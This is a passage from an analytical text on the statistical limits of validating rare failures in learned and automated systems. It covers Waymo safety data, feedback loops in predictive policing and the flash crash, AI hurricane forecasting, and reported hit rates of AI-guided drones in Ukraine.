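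Any detector of very rare events has this problem with false alarms. Oko did not learn from examples, so its false alarm did not come from the particular weaknesses of learned models. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concluded that the Soviet and Russian system could apparently detect a massive attack but was not dependable for smaller events. This broadly supports Petrov's distrust of a five-missile warning.

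The case shows that a person can use knowledge that a detector lacks, such as how an enemy would probably start a war. People often cite it as proof that a person should stay in control, but it is one success, and an officer who dismissed every small warning would also dismiss a real one.

An independent check is a more dependable safeguard than one officer's judgement. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes an American false alarm in 1979, when a check of the early-warning satellites found no launches. It adds that the satellites' most important function had been to assure policymakers that nobody had fired anything. A low base rate helps here, because it makes the absence of an alarm very trustworthy. Of the vehicles that the launcher detector does not flag, only about one in 99,000 is a launcher.

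### Learning from a few examples

Class imbalance means that one class has far fewer examples than another. If 50,000 training images have the same base rate as the vehicles above, 50 of them show launchers. A program that always answers "not a launcher" is then 99.9% accurate but misses every launcher.

Ordinary training pushes a model towards this answer. The algorithm lowers the average loss over each batch, and about 90% of batches of 100 images contain no launcher. Most training steps therefore improve only how the model handles other vehicles.

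Makers can give each launcher image more weight, or train the model on the same images many times. Both methods raise the penalty for missing a launcher during training, but neither adds information. A model can't learn what launchers look like in fog from pictures of fifty launchers taken on two sunny afternoons. If the makers collect extra launcher images from a different source, they may create a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia study, where the likely diagnosis could be predicted from where an X-ray was taken.

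Training on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles also creates a label shift, because launchers are far rarer in the field. If the model gives a vehicle a 99% probability of being a launcher, the odds are 99 to 1 in the balanced training set. In the field there are 999 other vehicles for each launcher, so the odds fall to about 0.1 to 1, a probability of 9% again. The makers can correct for this if they know or can estimate the base rate in the field.

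Test sets have the same shortage. A test set of 10,000 images with this base rate contains ten launchers. If the model finds all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of launchers, at 95% confidence, because a model that missed 26% would find all ten about one time in 20. The test set would give a very precise estimate of overall accuracy, but we could infer almost nothing from that estimate about the share of launchers the model misses.

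### Heavy tails

Some mistakes are also far more harmful than others. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 wrong strikes each kill one person, and the remaining one hits a crowded shelter and kills 500. The average is about 1.5 deaths per wrong strike. An army that studies its last 200 wrong strikes has an 82% chance of finding no shelter among them, in which case it would calculate an average of 1.0. If its records include one shelter, the average is about 3.5. No record of 200 strikes can therefore give an average close to 1.5.

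A distribution of harm has a heavy tail if very large events, though rare, are common enough to contribute much of the total. The standard mathematical example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event causes more than x units of harm is

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1

A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.1, the average harm is α / (α − 1), or 11 units, but about 93% of events cause less than that. The worst 1% of events account for about 66% of all harm. In an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, the worst 1% account for under 6%.

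With α = 1.1, one event in 1,000 causes more than about 530 units of harm. These rare events contribute about 6 of the 11 units in the average, so someone who has recorded several hundred events may well have seen none of them. If α is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the average of past events never settles, however long the record.

For 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 1.36 percentage points on the truck classifier's error rate, because each image scored either 0 or 1. If each case can instead result in anywhere from 0 to 500 deaths, the margin on the average number of deaths is 500 times as wide, or 6.8 deaths per case. If nobody can set an upper limit on the number of deaths, the inequality doesn't apply.

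Whether mistakes by autonomous weapons have a heavy tail is an empirical question. The harm that one strike with a small warhead can do is fairly limited, but a mistake that starts a wider war could do far more. This is why the 1983 warning mattered so much more than an ordinary false alarm.

Rare causes of failure can matter even when each failure is small, because there can be many of them. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Testers have almost no chance of finding any particular one of these faults, but a program with 10,000 of them would fail about twice a year, nearly always because of a fault that had not caused a failure before.

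### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply as many examples of a rare case as a developer needs. A developer who has no pictures of an aid convoy under army escort can generate thousands, each correctly labeled, with different vehicles, weather and camera angles. This can help with class imbalance, and it lets testers try situations that would be too dangerous to stage.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, used simulation in this way. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that the software itself might cause, because the reconstructions start from human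 mistakes.

Simulation doesn't show how often a situation occurs. The overall failure rate is

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) · P(failure | situation)

where the sum covers every possible situation. A good simulator can estimate the second factor. The first has to come from the world. If a simulator shows that a weapon wrongly attacks 20% of escorted aid convoys, and one engagement in 10,000 involves such a convoy, this mistake happens once in 50,000 engagements. If the enemy's advance fills the roads with refugees and aid, and the share rises to one in 500, it happens once in 2,500. Situations that nobody thought of don't appear in the simulator at all.

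In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then less about the number of trials than about the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was correct. A million clean runs support a low failure rate in the simulator, but they support one in the field only if the simulator matches it closely enough, which more simulated runs can't establish.

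### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for what a clean record proves. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

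p ≈ 3/n

Running 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1%. To support a rate below one in 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 trials without a failure, which takes more than eight years at 100 trials a day. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials, and two raise it to about 630,000.

With 95% confidence, a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good. Bayes' rule applies here as it does to alarms, so that chance also depends on how many of the systems entering the test are good.

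The rule also requires the trials to be a fair sample of the cases in use. Suppose a weapon passes 300,000 trials on a range, but 2% of the cases it will meet in war are of a kind not tested there. It might fail in all of them, so the trials support only a wartime failure rate below about 2%, which is 2,000 times the limit of one in 100,000 that a fair sample would support.

### Testing for very low failure rates

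Aircraft makers have faced this problem because regulators expect critical flight systems to fail extremely rarely. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the example of a system required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running ten copies day and night would wait about 114,000 years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years.

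Butler and Finelli also asked whether repairing faults as they appear could shorten the test. Testers would plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and project the trend. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs with one bug removed to under 0.1% with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 repairs, but the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume the trend holds far beyond the data.

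A system that makes few decisions is easier to test if the tests run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure is 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second and 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. They thought faster testing rarely helps with real-time control systems. It could help with a weapon that decides once per mission, but only in simulation, because nobody can stage a realistic engagement in a tenth of a second.

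Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure and a 1% chance that it will run for another 99,000. For there to be an even chance of another billion hours without failure, the observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

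Each repair improves a system's reliability less as testing continues, because testing first finds the faults that cause the most failures. In data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long run without failure to be confident that it hasn't.

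Other evidence can support a claim of reliability, including a simple design, mathematical proof and a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought that each of these helps, but that even together they fall short of the most demanding standards. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

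Littlewood and Strigini had shown how much evidence each claimed failure rate needs, and the practical limit depends on the system and the resources available. In 2011 they rejected some readers' interpretation that testing could never support a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Many people would accept weapons with failure rates far above one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because the technology that adds risk also protects its users from the enemy. If an army is satisfied with one failure in 100 engagements, it needs only 300 trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

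### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same method to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

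Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of autonomous cars before they went on sale. Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), agrees with them about what accident-free mileage can prove on its own, and says their argument assumes that neither the car nor its use changes.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The published figures imply about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, because with three observed crashes, the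 expected number is below about eight at 95% confidence.

The data don't yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even without a death, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's standard requires. But Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him. Waymo's car may not have been to blame, but the company's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

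Waymo's figures come from the company, although other researchers can check them against public crash reports. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. The researchers read the reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

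One objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that a comparison with ordinary drivers, some of them in old cars, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But emergency braking mostly prevents a car from running into the one in front, and Waymo's largest reduction in collisions between vehicles was at junctions, where it had 15 crashes with injuries compared with an expected 404.

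A stronger objection comes from Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who has argued that overall figures can understate unusual cases, as Infobae reports. A system with a low average can still have a serious weakness in some rare situation. Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, so a recent version could be worse than the total suggests.

These results are still much stronger than any public evidence for a learned model in military use. They show that large-scale experience can answer a question about rare failures, in this case serious injuries. They are also consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculation that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, which happen far more often than deaths. But the cars were already carrying passengers by then, and Waymo had relied on other evidence, including simulation and a formal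 safety argument, when it decided to put them on the road.

### Whether war offers the same evidence

Self-driving cars go through a very large number of ordinary trials in road traffic. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae. An army rarely uses most of its weapons in peacetime, then may use them very often in a war. A long war fought with cheap drones could supply enough engagements to judge reliability, but that evidence would not be available in the first months. Because every copy of a weapon runs the same model, a thousand launches against one new decoy are closer to a single trial than to a thousand independent ones.

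The outcome of a car journey is also easy to observe. A crash leaves damage and witnesses, and American rules require companies to report it. Even so, IIHS researchers had to remove duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes from the reports, and they judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough for a person to report. An army may never learn what its weapon hit, and it has reasons not to look too closely. The rule of three applies to a record with no known failures only if someone would have noticed any failures.

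Researchers can compare Waymo with people because the authorities have counted human crashes and miles for decades. The insurance institute's comparison drew on about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. No comparable record exists of how often soldiers misidentify vehicles, and the lack of one also hampered Project Maven. An army could create one by testing people and software on the same images. This would be worth doing, though it would measure only recognition and not the decision to fire.

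A driverless taxi company controls its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a system has been shown to work and is allowed to be used. Waymo's safety figures cover surface streets in five areas with hardly any snow. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service because of problems at construction sites, the Arizona Daily Star reports. An army can also restrict a weapon to certain areas, targets and weather, but it may lose a battle if it withdraws the weapon, and the enemy can choose to fight in conditions where the weapon isn't allowed.

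The largest difference is that hardly anyone on the road is trying to make the car fail. Pedestrians and other drivers want to avoid a crash, so situations that the software handles badly come up only by chance. The 271 million miles are evidence of how the car performs under those conditions. If a weapon fails in one case out of 100,000 and the enemy discovers which one, the enemy can produce it every day, and the earlier clean record no longer indicates how often the weapon will fail.

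Some military uses are closer to road traffic than others. A system that defends a ship in open water against incoming missiles examines few civilian objects, and its targets have a limited range of speeds and courses. Its makers can fire many test missiles at it and record every result. A few hundred realistic trials could support a modest claim about its reliability until the enemy introduces a new missile. When a weapon searches a town for military trucks, few of the objects it examines are targets, the innocent objects vary widely, and its mistakes are poorly recorded. A few hundred trials of this weapon would leave most of the situations that matter untested.

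## When small differences grow and predictions change events

Some military writers doubt that learning from data can work well in war, however much data an army has, because war is nonlinear. This description owes much to the historian Alan Beyerchen, whose *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992) argued that the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear, with a course nobody can calculate in advance. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) draws on Beyerchen to argue against AI in command. But "nonlinear" covers several problems, and some matter much more for learned models than others.

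### Nonlinear systems and nonlinear models

A linear system meets two conditions. Multiplying the input by some number multiplies the output by the same number, and the effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects:

f(au) = a · f(u)

f(u₁ + u₂) = f(u₁) + f(u₂)

A system that breaks either condition is nonlinear. For example, if a road carries 100 trucks an hour freely but jams at 120, the last 20 trucks cause far more delay than the first 20.

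A system's nonlinearity doesn't by itself stop a neural network from learning it, because the network can be nonlinear too. A neural network repeatedly adds up weighted inputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is nonlinear because applying it to 3 and −3 separately and adding the results gives 3, while applying it to their sum gives 0. With enough of these steps, a network can closely approximate almost any smooth relationship.

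### Sensitivity to starting conditions

Some nonlinear systems are hard to forecast because small differences grow. The logistic map, a standard example, produces a series of numbers between 0 and 1 from one short rule:

xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

With r = 2, differences shrink, and sequences starting at 0.2 and 0.3 are both within 0.001 of 0.5 after four steps. Differences grow when r = 4. If x = sin²θ, the next value is 4 · sin²θ · cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

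Errors in x also double on average with each step. After 20 steps an error has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so an initial error of one in a million fills the whole range and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

This limit applies even when the rule is known exactly. A model could work out the rule from three accurate pairs of successive values, since three points fix a parabola, but it would still fail at step 30, as would a person with the formula and a calculator. Short forecasts remain very good. Someone who measures x again every five steps, to one part in a million, keeps the typical error near 32 parts in a million. Long-run frequencies are also predictable. For almost every starting value, x is below 0.25 a third of the time.

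The important question for a weapon is therefore how far ahead it has to predict. Terminal guidance needs to predict a truck's position only a moment ahead, and each new camera image corrects the last estimate. A forecast of where the front line will be in six months gets no such correction before someone has to act on it.

### AI hurricane forecasts

The atmosphere is a good test of whether machine learning can work on nonlinear systems. In the early 1960s the mathematician Edward Lorenz found that a weather model with only three equations was extremely sensitive to its starting values. This sensitivity became known as the butterfly effect, from the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat could lead to a distant storm.

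AI models now forecast hurricanes better than earlier physics-based models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The meteorologist Michael Lowry, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), reports results for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting storms' paths were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official five-day forecasts. It predicted storm strength as well as the center did.

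Current models learn to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records. Earlier researchers had good reasons to think that forecasting from data alone was impossible. One estimate held that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas a neural network learns a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

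Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse training data also helps. Errors grow fastest in small, rapid motions of the air, which coarse data mostly leaves out. A network can learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems without tracking each one and inheriting its errors. In a simple simulated system, networks trained on complete data forecast the large-scale variables about seven times worse than networks trained on coarse data. The same pattern appeared in a real weather model, Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour at a time. This second comparison is less controlled, because the hourly version also reuses its own output 24 times as often.

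Even the better version loses its skill after about nine days, so learning has not removed the limit on forecasts. Forecasters deal with the remaining uncertainty by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, as Freedman (2025) explains in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*. If the results stay close together, the forecast is less sensitive to small errors. Google DeepMind now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm. But *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent AI models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, so close agreement between scenarios could sometimes give false reassurance.

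The models have other weaknesses. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, says that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, attributes the difficulty of predicting storm strength to sparse observations over the open ocean. Lowry reports that the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted strength less accurately in 2025 than a simple average of past storms would have. Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, because Google's model gave forecasters unusual confidence, about three days ahead, that Hurricane Melissa would rapidly strengthen before it hit Jamaica that year. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite studies in which AI models failed to forecast extremes with no precedent in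 their training data, which is a form of distribution shift.

These forecasts show that nonlinearity doesn't always prevent learning, but the atmosphere is a favourable case. It obeys the same physical laws every year, though the climate is slowly changing. Satellites, aircraft and weather stations record it constantly, and physics-based models combine their measurements into a complete picture for training. Forecasting a hurricane's path also doesn't alter it. An army has patchier records, enemy behaviour follows no equally stable laws, and military forecasts often lead to actions that change what happens next.

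### Predictions that change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Their example is a bank that predicts a customer is at high risk of default and therefore charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. The distribution of the data then depends on the model, so they write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use.

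The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data. Each round chooses the parameters that would have done best on the data the previous model produced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{(x,y) ~ D(θ_t)} [ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

If this process settles down, it reaches a stable point, a model that retraining no longer changes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it always does so if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss function has minimum curvature γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never settle.

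Suppose a model predicts the share of trucks that will use a northern road, and an army distributes its strikes accordingly. Without strikes, the share is 90%, and for each percentage point in the prediction, the strikes move half a point of traffic to another road. The first model predicts 90%, and the actual share falls to 45%. The retrained model predicts 45%, so the army strikes the road less and the share rises to 67.5%. The next model predicts 67.5%, and the share falls to about 56%. The error halves each time, and the predictions and the actual share both settle at 60%.

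If each point in the prediction drives away a full point of traffic, the first prediction of 90% empties the road. The next model predicts 0%, the strikes stop, and the share returns to 90%. A prediction of 45% would have been exactly right, but retraining never reaches it and the predictions keep alternating between 90% and 0%. This model is trained to minimise squared error, which makes γ/β equal to 1, so this case lies just outside the guarantee.

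Like the guarantee for drift, this guarantee also requires a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that researchers have extended such results to some of them. It assumes that the same model always produces the same response, which would be false if drivers learned the army's habits or an enemy deliberately adapted. A stable model can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest expected loss once the model's effect on the data is counted.

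### Predictive policing

Feedback can also make a wrong model look right. For example, two districts might have equal amounts of crime, but old records happen to show 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Each day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one crime there. After 100 days, the records show 111 crimes in the first district and 10 in the second. The patrol has found crime where the program predicted it every day, but the program is wrong that the first district has more crime.

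In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this effect in an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police forces. They ran it on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal (Science News, *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*). In a further simulation, they assumed that police would find additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm then recommended those places more and more strongly. Lum explains in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that even records that were representative at first would become unrepresentative in this way.

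The study provides better evidence for the mechanism than for the amount of harm. It did not examine predictions that any police force had used, as The Markup (2021) points out. Critics also objected that PredPol didn't predict drug crime. Lum replied that the researchers chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police.

The algorithm came from a method for predicting aftershocks, where this problem hardly arises. Seismographs record an earthquake wherever it happens, but police don't observe every place equally, according to a comparison quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). An army that sends its drones wherever a model expects missile launchers has the same problem, because it will find launchers mostly where it looks.

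*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves in a mathematical model that this loop occurs, and shows how changing the program's inputs can stop it and let the program learn the true crime rates. Crime reports from the public weaken the loop but do not remove it. In the example of the two districts, the police could divide each district's recorded crimes by its days of patrol, provided they sometimes patrolled the second district. An army could likewise send some drones to places chosen at random, though this would leave fewer flights over the most likely ones.

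### The flash crash

Automated systems can also create feedback by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares briefly fell by almost 1,000 points. In the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), American regulators traced the crash to an investor who was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor's program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

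High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200 more than they had started with. Under the 9% rule, the program had to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that trading alone. It used volume as a measure of how plentiful buyers were, but its own sales helped make that measure misleading. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the official account quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

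The sale was not the only cause. In *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, Chilton (2010) notes that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry found the official explanation unconvincing. The selling program followed a fixed, human-written rule, so the crash is evidence about interacting automated systems in general, not about the weaknesses of learned models. Testing the program alone, in a market that did not react to it, would not have exposed the problem.

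The philosopher David Danks asks in IEEE Spectrum whether military AI systems could interact in a similar way. He notes that markets now have rules to limit such crashes. Two hostile armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can suspend their activity, and neither can test its weapons against the other's real software before a war.

### How far war is nonlinear

Beyerchen finds that Clausewitz treats interaction, friction and chance as sources of unpredictability. The evidence here most strongly supports interaction. Clausewitz wrote that war's results are unpredictable because war directs the will at something that reacts. The road example and the policing simulation both show that reactions can make past data a poor guide, and the flash crash shows a similar feedback loop in a real market. None of these examples requires extreme sensitivity to starting conditions. They also suggest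 that predictions may settle if the reaction is weak.

Beyerchen's idea of chance includes the growth of causes too small to notice. The logistic map shows that this can happen even under a simple, fully known rule. But the hurricane forecasts show that useful predictions may still be possible days ahead, and nobody has measured how quickly small differences grow in a war. The rate probably varies a great deal, since a lost message might decide one battle and make no difference to the next.

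None of these results gives much support to the concept of friction, the accumulation of minor mishaps that makes simple tasks difficult. A learned model could even help an army estimate some of this friction, such as how often trucks break down, if the causes stay much the same.

Beyerchen's evidence is a close reading of *On War*, Clausewitz's main book, so it shows what Clausewitz probably thought better than it shows how wars behave. His conclusion is also narrower than some uses of it. He wrote that exact calculation cannot predict the course of a war, but he accepted that commanders can work with probabilities and that some relationships in war are close to linear. He gave the weather as an example of a nonlinear system, and AI models now forecast it from past data.

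## AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the most field evidence on how learned models perform against an adapting opponent. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. People fly most of them remotely, but some carry software that does part of the work. Most public information about this software comes from the armies that use it and the companies that sell it.

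### Four jobs for software

News reports use "AI drone" for very different systems. The software can do four separate jobs:

| Job | What the software does | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Works out where the drone is from its own sensors | Routine in Ukraine; Russia has it too |
| Automatic target recognition | Finds and classifies possible targets in images | Routine in Ukraine; many errors reported on Russian drones |
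| Terminal guidance | Steers the drone to a target that a person has chosen | Common on both sides, but on a minority of drones |
| Full autonomy | Selects a target and attacks it | Tests and limited use, mostly by Russia |

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the most detailed account of the first three and covers the war up to the end of 2024. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Ukraine's long-range drones compare camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so they can follow a route when jamming blocks satellite signals. One model reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flew parts of the route by itself, but operators mostly steered the final approach by hand.

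In *Salon*, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes an example of terminal guidance from November 2025, in which a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator but still struck the target he had chosen, probably a Russian tank. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use one model that takes over for the last 500 metres.

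Russia has put basic AI guidance into its cheapest drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that every mass-produced type of the Molniya, a simple aircraft made of foam and plywood, has some AI functions as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya type in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a far more expensive attack drone. The Molniya's terminal guidance follows whatever the operator marked, without classifying it.

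Makers' claims about such software need checking. The Lancet's maker said that a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and it stresses the Lancet's improved AI guidance in its publicity. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

Nobody has published a reliable count of AI-guided drones. Ukraine bought 10,000 in 2024, or about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. According to an estimate reported by Breaking Defense (2025), the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that AI-guided drones still seemed to be a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides had deployed. Those millions include drones from earlier years, so the AI-guided share of new drones may be higher.

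### The reported hit rates

CSIS reports that drones with "autonomous navigation", which here mainly means terminal guidance, hit their targets about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones without it. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which are informed estimates and not trial results. Some of the companies sell the guidance modules.

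The hit rates are consistent with some of the report's other numbers. Interviewees said that a target that used to take eight or nine drones now takes one or two. If each drone has a 12% chance of hitting, a hit takes about eight drones on average, and if the chance is 75%, it takes 1.3. But both sets of numbers may come from the same people, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is accurate. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which is right only if the original rate was near 20%. If it was 10%, the improvement would be seven or eight times.

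The comparison also depends on the pilots' skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30–50% of the time without the software, so a rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. If the best units got the first modules, or saved them for clear days, some of the improvement came from the pilots or the weather.

CSIS does not give the number of flights behind the percentages or define an attempt. The definition affects the hit rate because a drone can fail before the software takes over. Suppose 40% of drones crash or lose contact on the way, and the software hits the target in 75% of the remaining cases. The hit rate is then 75% if an attempt begins when the operator marks a target, but 45% if it begins at launch. "Hit" is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", which usually means hitting the tank, but not necessarily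 where it would destroy it.

The report's largest gap is that it gives no figure for how often a drone switched to another object after the operator had marked one, or hit something the operator had misidentified. It also doesn't separate results by season, terrain or strength of jamming.

More recent totals can't fill these gaps. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports that Ukraine's specialised drone branch flew 435,700 strike missions from September to November 2026 and hit 188,145 targets. That is about 43 targets per 100 missions, well above the 10–20% that CSIS gives for unguided drones. But these totals cover every kind of drone, and one mission may hit several targets. Better pilots could also explain part of the difference.

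CSIS's other main finding is that the range of target recognition grew from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A longer range gives the operator more time and lets the software take over earlier. But designers can also gain range by accepting more false alarms, and CSIS gives no error rate, so it is hard to tell how much the software improved. One Ukrainian system sorts objects into classes that include civilian cars, minivans and trucks as well as tanks and armoured vehicles. CSIS doesn't report how often the system confuses civilian vehicles with military ones, the figure that matters most for civilians' safety.

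Despite these gaps, terminal guidance probably helps a great deal. Even the 45% in the example above is about three times the usual rate for unguided drones. Both armies have also kept paying for the technology, and Russia fits it to drones that cost a few hundred dollars, which would make little sense if it didn't work. This is good evidence against any general claim that such software fails in war.

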